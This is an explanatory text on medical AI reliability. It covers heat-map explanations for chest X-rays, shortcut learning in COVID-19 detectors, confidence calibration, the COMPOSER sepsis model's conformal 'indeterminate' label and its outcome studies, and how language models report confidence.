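A doctor needs to know whether a particular finding is likely to be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map gives any warning of such errors. They trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then used them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

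For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest, as opposed to the arms, the background or the lettering. They then calculated how often a correct finding had more concentrated heat than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the map is no better than chance at distinguishing correct findings from wrong ones. For comparison, they made the same calculation using the model's margin, which is how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

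| Source of X-rays | Heat on the chest | Model's margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heat maps were not useful for detecting errors at the first two sites. They helped somewhat in Hanoi, but less than the margin did. The researchers also fitted a formula at the NIH that combined the heat maps with the margin. When they used it elsewhere, adding the heat maps brought no meaningful improvement, and in Hanoi it made error detection worse. Findings with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the model reported at each hospital.

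The measure is crude because it counts heat anywhere in the chest as plausible, even if it is in the wrong lung or on a drain, and no radiologist looked at the maps. A person might do better by checking whether the highlighted spot looks abnormal. Some of the false alarms at the NIH may have been real findings, because the NIH labels came from written reports. The results from Stanford and Hanoi don't have this weakness, because several radiologists had agreed on each label. These results fit the way Grad-CAM works, since whatever wrongly raises a score is usually in the chest too.

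### COVID-19 detectors that read the lettering

Heat maps can still help researchers find a fault. In 2020 several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks from similar data. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

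The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, and those networks also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

Heat maps gave the first clues to the reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted laterality markers, as well as arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 images. No test on the original sources would have revealed this. Other highlighted areas were harder to interpret. Heat on the shoulders, the diaphragm or the edge of the image might mean that the network was using the patient's position, but a heat map can't show position directly.

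### What altered images revealed

DeGrave and colleagues generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to differ for the model to reach another conclusion. They trained a second pair of networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 group, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier, and cloudy lungs are a real sign of the disease. The networks also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably switched their diagnosis when given the altered images.

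The generated images gave more information than the heat maps because they showed what had changed as well as where. A doctor can judge a specific feature such as a cloudier lung, but a heat map that highlights the lungs doesn't identify which feature mattered. However, each generated image changed several features together, so it couldn't show which of them had switched the diagnosis.

To find out, the researchers edited single features by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and a marker typical of the others lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The researchers also moved the collarbones to the top edge of an X-ray, their usual position in the COVID-19 images, and the predicted odds rose again. Like changing the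 ward code on the kidney screen, these experiments could have shown that the features had no effect.

The study complicates the argument for relying on validation instead of explanation, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainability should be a condition for clinical use. Their evidence supports requiring developers to investigate a model with explainability methods, but it doesn't show that a doctor benefits from seeing one heat map beside one X-ray. Ghassemi and colleagues also distinguish between these two uses.

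Later work has found shortcuts that a doctor could not discover by looking at heat maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to the training photographs. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM could not explain these mistakes because the patch was absent from the photographs. Similarly, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may miss a patient who has not yet been treated, and her heat map will not reveal this reliance because she has no drain to highlight.

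A shortcut can also be invisible to people. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that models can predict a patient's sex from images in which people can't see any sign of it. Their method compares each region's importance across many maps and looks for regions linked to an attribute such as sex. It needs data from a whole collection of patients, so it is a tool for auditors.

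*RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. Adding one disease raised models' scores for unrelated ones, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise sick people in general. When the researchers included such images in training, the models relied less on this shortcut. The method depends on the generator changing only what it was asked to change, so radiologists checked its images first.

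### A randomized study with biased models

Unlike these experiments, a randomized study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023 involved doctors making decisions. It tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

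The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One such biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

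Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with AI, with the change from 73.0% in brackets.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The standard model helped a little, but the biased models did much more harm than it did good. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 2.0 to 6.9 points with heat maps and 0.5 to 5.2 points without them.

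With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because this range includes zero, the study doesn't establish that heat maps helped, but it doesn't establish that they were useless either. The data are reasonably consistent with a benefit of 5 points, which would be larger than the whole gain from the standard model, and with a harm of 2 points. By a rough calculation, the study would have needed about twice as many clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 5 points.

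The interval does make it unlikely that heat maps fully offset the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model. That loss was 11.3 points, so even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave accuracy about 4 points lower. Clinicians who saw heat maps were also between 4.9 and 13.2 points less accurate with a biased model than with no AI.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation, not the differences between written cases and real patients or between these biases and the ones in commercial software. The study's design also favored heat maps in one respect, because the biased models' maps highlighted plainly irrelevant areas. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted low bone density. This gave clinicians a visible warning, whereas most of the false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues studied had heat on the chest, as correct findings did.

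### Whether training or better explanations would help

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were not radiologists, and some may not have realised that heat on the bones was a reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia. Training could plausibly help. The 2026 guide for radiologists advises checking whether the heat falls on labels or artefacts. If two methods disagree, it warns against choosing the map that matches one's own opinion.

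Even perfectly trained readers could catch only the errors that are visible in the map. For fewer than 3% of the findings DenseNet-121 reported, the map had a smaller share of its heat on the chest than it would have if the heat were spread evenly over the image. A doctor who rejected all of those findings would still accept nearly all the false alarms. Training might backfire if doctors learned to treat heat in the right place as a good sign. Any course would need testing on wrong predictions, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood AI explanations better than they did. Training in AI also did not seem to protect the physicians in Pakistan from errors in ChatGPT's advice.

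More accurate heat maps would address a different problem, doubt about where the model found its evidence. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the map already highlighted the bones, so a more accurate one would have given the same warning. MedicalPatchNet reduces doubt about location by making its predictions from separate patches of the X-ray, so the map is part of the model's calculation. A doctor would still have to guess what the model had detected in a highlighted patch.

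The other trials in the 2026 review don't suggest that adding visual detail is enough to improve accuracy. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were mistakes. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases less accurately when the AI's advice included maps of the tumour's location.

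A counterfactual image would probably have been more useful against the biased models. Suppose a screen showed the patient's X-ray with a pneumonia score of 85%, next to a version with denser bones and a score of 30%. A doctor would see at once that the model was responding to something irrelevant, without having to interpret a red patch. But the image would have to be accurate, and a doctor can't easily check that the generator changed only the bones.

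The review favours counterfactual images, similar past cases and named concepts such as an irregular border, but the evidence is thin. The largest study of counterfactual images had 118 participants, who understood and trusted them more than heat maps. But the participants were not medical experts, and trusting an explanation more is no advantage when the model is wrong. Sixteen clinicians who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. For prostate scans, seven radiologists responded well to concept-based explanations, while ten in a separate study rated heat maps and related methods poorly. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria, which included the number of clinicians.

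Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found they did, two found they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Alternatives to heat maps can also mislead clinicians. In the study with mixed results, six clinicians who saw typical examples and scores for named features became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

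Both studies with a positive result made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed them similar past cases instead of a heat map, and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. Comparing alternatives may work better because a doctor has to weigh the evidence before accepting an answer. But the studies had 16 and 10 clinicians, far too few to show whether this approach would have prevented the losses that Jabbour and colleagues measured.

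## Confidence percentages and a sepsis system that can decline to answer

In Chapagai and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the distance between a model's score and its threshold was a better warning of false alarms than the heat map. Many tools display a number like this as a percentage, such as "pneumonia, 92% confident". A doctor would probably think this means the tool is right for 92 of every 100 such patients. But the figure usually comes from the last step of a neural network's calculation, and nothing in that step ensures that it matches the probability of being right.

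### Where "92% confident" comes from

Suppose a network chooses among three causes of a patient's breathlessness. Its final layer gives each cause a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the three results.

| Cause | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Displayed confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
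| Pneumonia | 5.0 | 148.4 | 92% |
| Heart failure | 2.3 | 10.0 | 6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2% |

The percentages add up to 100 whatever image the network receives. If the patient has a blood clot in the lung, which is not one of the three choices, the software still divides 100% among those three. It would do the same with an X-ray of a knee. The 92% means only that the raw score for pneumonia is well above the other two.

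Training also tends to inflate the figure. Developers adjust a network to increase its confidence in the correct diagnosis for each training patient. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, the easiest way to raise that confidence further is to enlarge the raw scores. Doubling the three scores in the table would raise 92% to 99.5% without changing the diagnosis. The network then gives equally high figures for new patients, whom it classifies less accurately.

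### Risk, confidence in a label and uncertainty about the estimate

The 32% on the kidney screen was the patient's risk of kidney injury. If the software had to choose a label, it would choose "no kidney injury" with 68% confidence. Both figures come from the same calculation, but 68% sounds much more reassuring. High confidence is also easy to achieve when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients have sepsis, software that labels everyone "no sepsis, 95% confident" is right 95% of the time but never finds a case.

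Neither figure shows how uncertain the estimate itself is. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues (2024) compare two estimates of a 31% risk, one with a range of 29% to 33% and the other with a range of 5% to 95%. They argue that a doctor should not rely on the second at all, although a screen that displays only "31%" would look the same in both cases.

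Developers can estimate such a range by refitting the model on many samples of the training patients and recording how much one patient's prediction changes. A narrow range means the choice of sample made little difference, but it doesn't rule out an error that every version shares. In the kidney example, every refitted model would probably learn the ward code, and they might all predict a figure close to 32%.

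Sometimes it isn't clear what a percentage refers to. Gray and colleagues entered a 54-year-old woman's details into BASH-GN, a calculator for sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The result was 30.9%, labelled low risk. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnea, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it during 31% of the time she is asleep.

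### Measuring and correcting calibration

Suppose a tool assigns each of 300 patients a risk of 10%, 50% or 90%, and a hospital then counts how many have the condition.

| Patients | Displayed risk | Patients with the condition | Corrected risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 25 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 75 | 75% |

A reliability curve plots the observed rate in each group against the displayed risk. A perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Here the curve is too flat because the low displayed risks are too low and the high ones are too high.

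The expected calibration error is the average gap between displayed and observed rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group. The gaps are 15, 0 and 15 percentage points, so the error is 10 points. This measure depends on how the analyst groups the patients. If all 300 formed a single group, the average displayed risk and the observed rate would both be 50%, and the error would be zero.

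The Brier score averages the squared gap between each patient's displayed risk and outcome, so it doesn't require grouping patients. A patient with a displayed risk of 10% contributes 0.9², or 0.81, if she has the condition and 0.1², or 0.01, if she doesn't. The average over the 300 patients is 0.223. Lower is better, but the score combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor.

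The calibration intercept and slope describe the kind of error. Analysts fit the formula

log-odds of having the condition = a + b × log-odds of the displayed risk

where a is the intercept and b is the slope. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In the example, the displayed risks of 10% and 90% have log-odds of −2.2 and 2.2, while the observed rates of 25% and 75% have log-odds of −1.1 and 1.1, so the slope is 0.5. Analysts usually calculate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that it measures whether the risks are too high or too low overall. It is 0 here, because the displayed risks add up to 150 cases and 150 patients have the condition.

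Temperature scaling corrects predictions that are too extreme. Developers divide every raw score by one number, the temperature, which they choose so that the resulting confidence best fits the outcomes of patients left out of training. With only two possible outcomes, this means dividing the log-odds by the temperature. A temperature of 2 produces the corrected risks in the table, and would lower the 92% for pneumonia to 71%. The order of the diagnoses stays the same. But a single number can't correct a model that is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others.

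### Why calibration fails at another hospital

Half of the patients in the example have the condition. Suppose another hospital buys the corrected tool, but only a quarter of its patients have the condition, or 150 out of 600. Sick patients there have the same range of test results as before, and so do healthy ones.

| Patients | Displayed risk | Patients with the condition | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
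| 250 | 25% | 25 | 10% |
| 200 | 50% | 50 | 25% |
| 150 | 75% | 75 | 50% |

Every displayed risk is now too high, because healthy patients make up more of each group. The displayed risks add up to 275 cases, but only 150 occur.

| Measure | Original tool | After temperature scaling | Scaled tool at the second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected calibration error | 10 points | 0 points | 21 points |
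| Brier score | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The intercept reveals the problem, but the AUROC does not, and neither does the Brier score if the hospital only compares it with the developer's figure. Subtracting 1.1 from every patient's log-odds would fix the predictions, but the hospital has to know its own rate of disease first. Another round of temperature scaling would not help, because a risk of 50% has log-odds of zero and stays at 50% whatever the temperature.

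Real hospitals also differ in which tests they order and how sick their patients are, so adjusting for the rate of disease may not be enough. Even local training does not guarantee well-calibrated percentages. Dutta and colleagues found that the updated Epic model still had relatively poor calibration in Massachusetts despite its high AUROC.

### How COMPOSER identifies unfamiliar patients

A correction based on thousands of typical patients may be wrong for someone unlike any of them. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, uses a separate check to identify such patients and labels them "indeterminate" instead of giving them a risk score (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

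Every hour, the software collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and a few facts such as age and length of stay. It first gives older measurements less weight. At the developers' initial setting, a 24-hour-old result counts for 54% as much as a new one, and training then adjusts this rate for each measurement. The developers wanted the model to account for how old a result is without learning that doctors test sicker patients more often. That habit differs between hospitals, and it is one way doctors' suspicions can affect a score, as they probably did in the first Epic model.

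A neural network then condenses the data into 40 numbers. The software compares these with two reference sets drawn from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. For each set, it measures how unusual the new patient is by adding up her similarity to all the examples, and does the same for each example. The value p is the share of examples that are at least as unusual as she is. The patient gets a risk score if p is above 0.05 for either set. Otherwise the result is indeterminate.

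Suppose each reference set has 1,000 examples. For one patient, 30 of the septic examples and 12 of the non-septic ones are at least as unusual as she is. Her p-values are 0.03 and 0.012, so COMPOSER gives no score. If 80 septic examples were at least as unusual, the first p-value would be 0.08 and a second network would calculate her risk. The higher p-value would mean only that the model had learned from patients like her, not that she had sepsis.

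This method is called conformal prediction. Here it measures how familiar a patient's data are, which is different from how close the score is to the alarm threshold. A patient with ordinary results can have a borderline score, and the software might withhold a score of 99% because the patient's results are highly unusual.

### The 2021 evaluation

The developers tested COMPOSER on past records from intensive care units and emergency departments in San Diego and at Emory University in Atlanta. The training and test data covered 515,720 patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.925 to 0.953 across the groups. In emergency departments, the model rejected 14% to 16% of the hours labeled non-septic and 7% to 10% of those labeled septic. Typically, about 1% of septic patients had every relevant hour rejected, so the model could not have produced an alert for them.

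At Emory's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network with the same number of inputs, but the share of alarms that were correct barely changed, from 13.0% to 13.4%. If both figures count the same alarms, the number of correct alarms must have fallen almost as much, although more than 90% of septic patients still had at least one correct alarm. Nurses would have been interrupted far less often, but would have had little more reason to believe any particular alarm.

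It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the indeterminate label. The ordinary network lacked both COMPOSER's reference sets and its treatment of old measurements. Comparing COMPOSER with and without the familiarity check would have separated their effects.

The results from the two emergency departments fit the example of the second hospital. The AUROC was almost the same, 0.945 in San Diego and 0.938 at Emory, but 20.1% of alarms were correct in San Diego and 13.4% at Emory. Sepsis was rarer at Emory, where 2.7% of patient-hours counted as septic, compared with 4.7% in San Diego. The familiarity check can't correct for this, because each patient may look ordinary even when the mix of patients has changed.

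The study also compared COMPOSER with the version of Epic's alert then in use in San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour. In the emergency department the two rates were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.050, and a larger share of Epic's alarms were correct (35.9% against 20.8%). But COMPOSER's alarms there came a median of one hour before doctors suspected infection, while Epic's came about six minutes before.

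### What a conformal guarantee covers

Developers more often use conformal prediction to display a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Suppose a developer takes 99 patients whose data were not used to train the network and subtracts the network's confidence in each patient's true diagnosis from 100%. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 90th result is 85%. For every new patient, the software displays all diagnoses with a confidence of at least 15%. The patient in the first table would get "pneumonia" alone. A patient with confidences of 55%, 40% and 5% would get "pneumonia or heart failure".

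This works because a new patient's result is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the softmax percentages are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be long. But it requires the new patient to come from the same population as the 99, so it can fail when the tool moves to another hospital.

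The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of the first 900 (95%) but only 45 of the last 100 (45%), which is exactly 90% overall. If the last 100 are patients with weakened immune systems, a doctor who treats only such patients will see sets that omit the true diagnosis more often than they include it. Developers can calibrate a group like this separately, but they have to know that it needs this and have enough patients in it.

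At COMPOSER's threshold of 0.05, the model would reject at most about 5% of patients from the same populations as its reference sets if those sets were random samples. They were not, because the developers chose examples partly for having few missing values and low prediction error. In practice, the model rejected far more than 5% of non-septic hours, even in San Diego. The threshold also has no bearing on whether the scores of accepted patients are correct. Shashikumar and colleagues describe it as corresponding to 95% confidence, which a hospital could easily mistake for the accuracy of the alarms, but about four out of five alarms in San Diego's emergency departments were false.

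### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live in San Diego's two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

When a patient's score crossed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the risk of severe sepsis and the model's top reasons. The software did not send alerts for patients who had already started the hospital's sepsis treatment. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. The software sent about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of them.

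An indeterminate result did not set off an alert, so a nurse who saw no alert could not tell whether the model had classified the patient as low-risk or rejected the patient's data. In 2021 the developers had acknowledged that it was not obvious how users should treat indeterminate patients differently from low-risk ones. They suggested separating the reasons for rejection so that missing data, for example, could prompt a nurse to arrange more tests.

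| Patients with sepsis | Deaths in hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| After COMPOSER | 9.5% |
| After, as predicted without COMPOSER | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) |

The study reports that deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, by comparing the observed 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same months without COMPOSER. The observed fall was 0.8 points, or 8%. The study estimates that COMPOSER saved 22 lives. About nine of these correspond to the observed fall, and the other 13 to a rise in deaths that the statistical model predicted but that did not happen.

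Such a prediction is reasonable in principle. The months after the launch ran from December to April, and more patients with sepsis die in winter. The statistical model also accounted for crowding, COVID-19, age and severity of illness. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. By a simple calculation that ignores season, a difference of 0.8 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

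Both departments began using the new system for all patients at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The hospitals had also spent months surveying and teaching nurses, which could have improved sepsis care without any software. The fall was statistically significant at one hospital, which serves many patients with little access to care, but not at the other.

The definition of sepsis is another problem because it requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to order these for less sick patients, more mild cases would count as sepsis and the death rate would fall even if nobody's treatment improved. The hospitals recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. But winter infections could account for the increase, and the patients' average severity was almost unchanged, so additional mild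 cases probably don't fully explain the lower death rate.

Some changes in treatment were consistent with a real benefit. Of the patients, 53.4% received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when a nurse notified a doctor than when she dismissed or ignored the alert. That comparison is weaker evidence, because nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked sickest.

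Boussina and colleagues recognise that a study without randomisation can't establish that COMPOSER caused the improvement, and they call for randomised trials at several hospitals. They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether the indeterminate label or the list of reasons contributed, because every alert came from the same system in the same format.

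### COMPOSER since 2024

San Diego now has a version of COMPOSER that also uses a language model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports its deployment in both emergency departments from May 2024. If COMPOSER's score is above 0.75, the software sends an alert as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The software then ranks the possible diagnoses and sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

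The new version of COMPOSER addresses uncertainty about borderline scores, whereas the indeterminate label addresses unfamiliar data. Among 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, 58.2% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. Each version caught 70.8% of sepsis cases.

This is a much larger improvement in the accuracy of alarms than the 2021 study found. But notes often record that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the language model may partly be repeating that suspicion. The same problem made the first Epic model look better than it was. Testing the new version only on notes written before a doctor first suspected infection would show how much of the gain remains. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study of the Epic model, is a co-author of the new study.

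The 2025 study also shows how much the reliability of an alarm depends on who is being tested. In an earlier group of patients, 22.6% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct. Among those whose doctors had already ordered cultures and antibiotics, 55.4% were correct, although the model caught a similar share of sepsis cases. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study at several hospitals, used COMPOSER scores from 0 to 11 and classed 6 or more as "sepsis probable", a term meant for a chance of at least 50%. It calculated the scores when doctors already suspected sepsis. The same label could be badly misleading if it were used when screening everyone in an emergency department.

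COMPOSER is also now a commercial product. *A Race Against Time* (2026), a press release from the health data company SEQSTER, announces a partnership with Clairyon, which markets COMPOSER as its flagship model. The release calls the 17% reduction in deaths proven and says wider use could save another 50,000 lives. One before-and-after study at two emergency departments does not justify either statement. Boussina, Shamim Nemati and Atul Malhotra, who co-wrote that study, co-founded Clairyon and own shares in it, according to a disclosure in UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026).

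Research on the language-model version continues. UC San Diego's *Aaron Boussina* page lists an August 2026 article about that version's usefulness and acceptance among clinicians.

### What deployed tools show about uncertainty

Few tools have anything like an indeterminate label. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 clinical tools described in papers published up to March 2024. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had validated it in practice, or it was publicly available, so some of the 130 may have few users.

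Ninety of the tools expressed uncertainty, but 68 of them showed only a plain probability, such as "risk 70%". A few showed a range around the probability. Others used a phrase such as "10 out of 100" or rows of small figures with the affected people coloured in. These last two formats clarify what a percentage refers to, but they don't show whether it is accurate or how stable the estimate is.

Many tools also sorted patients into categories such as low and high risk. Only 35 papers explained how the developers had chosen the boundaries, and in 17 of those the choice was arbitrary. One tool, for example, classified any risk below 50% as low. For a disease that can kill within hours, a doctor would want to act at a much lower risk.

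The developers most often evaluated their tools with the AUROC, which 96 of the 130 papers reported. Calibration plots and Brier scores were less common. Only one paper tested the effect of an explicit "unsure" result, by checking whether it reduced the number of missed cases.

### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

An accurate percentage helps only if people use it well. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) was an early test of this, in which clinicians with different amounts of experience classified images of skin lesions with several kinds of AI support. Seeing a probability for each possible diagnosis helped them more than seeing similar images with known diagnoses, and the least experienced gained most. But when the researchers made the AI faulty, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts, so the most helpful display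 did not reliably protect them from the AI's errors.

One reason may be that confidence scores are least informative when people need them most. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, not clinicians, who competed in teams with AI systems. The players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two systems with explanations and confidence scores. When people and AI disagreed, the scores were little better than chance at showing who was right. On one question, one system suggested carbon with 93% confidence, while another suggested nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. The systems used different kinds of language models, so the same percentage from two of them may not have meant the same thing. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, making players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

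*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its performance on past cases similar to the current one improved them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The abstract does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the size of the benefit for doctors is uncertain.

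The result makes sense given that the 90% guarantee was an overall figure and coverage in one group was only 45%. A doctor treating a patient in that group would learn nothing useful from the overall figure, but could discover the problem from a record of similar patients. Participants in the experiment made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better.

Such a record depends on what the software counts as similar. If it matched patients by age and diagnosis but the errors were concentrated in one ward, the record could look good even for a patient in that ward. Close matches may also be rare. If the tool was right about eight of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A screen that displayed only "80% correct in similar cases" would therefore have the same fault as a bare "92% confident".

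## Language models that report their own confidence and reasoning

A doctor who asks a language model such as ChatGPT for a diagnosis can also ask it for a confidence percentage and a rationale. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one. It produces "pulmonary embolism", "because her oxygen level is low" and "90% confident" by this same process.

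The 90% is a stated confidence, and the model can produce it without calculating how often it is right in such cases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people sound when they are confident, but not how often their confidence is justified. The chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before or with its answer, may likewise resemble how doctors justify a diagnosis without describing what determined the model's diagnosis.

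Training can improve both the confidence percentage and the reasoning a model reports, so neither is necessarily wrong. But readers can't tell whether they are right by reading them more closely. To check the percentage, evaluators need a set of questions with known answers. They can check the reasoning only by changing what the model receives and seeing what happens to its answer.

### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

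Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" and states a confidence of 95%. Just before writing the letter, it gave B a token probability of 70% and C 20%. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the answer can vary between runs. When researchers ask the question ten times, the model chooses B eight times, so its agreement with itself is 80%.

The token probability comes from the model's actual calculation, but Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that it is the probability of the next token, not of the diagnosis. If the model has just written "so the answer must be B", its final answer will almost certainly be B, even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer. Measuring agreement across repeated runs avoids this problem because each run produces new reasoning. But it takes several times as much computation, and a model can make the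 same mistake in every run.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Stated confidence was typically 90% or more for each model, and typically 100% for GPT-3.5, which answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

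The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models. Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one. For each score, the researchers also chose the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers.

| GPT-4o's score | AUROC | Correct above threshold | Correct below threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 95% | 79% |
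| Token probability | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |

Token probability did better than stated confidence for all nine models. For the weakest, Phi-3-Mini, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. But the models wrote their answers without reasoning first, which favours token probability, and doctors often can't see token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide them at the time.

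### Newer models and harder questions

Stated confidence has become more accurate since then. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

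| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
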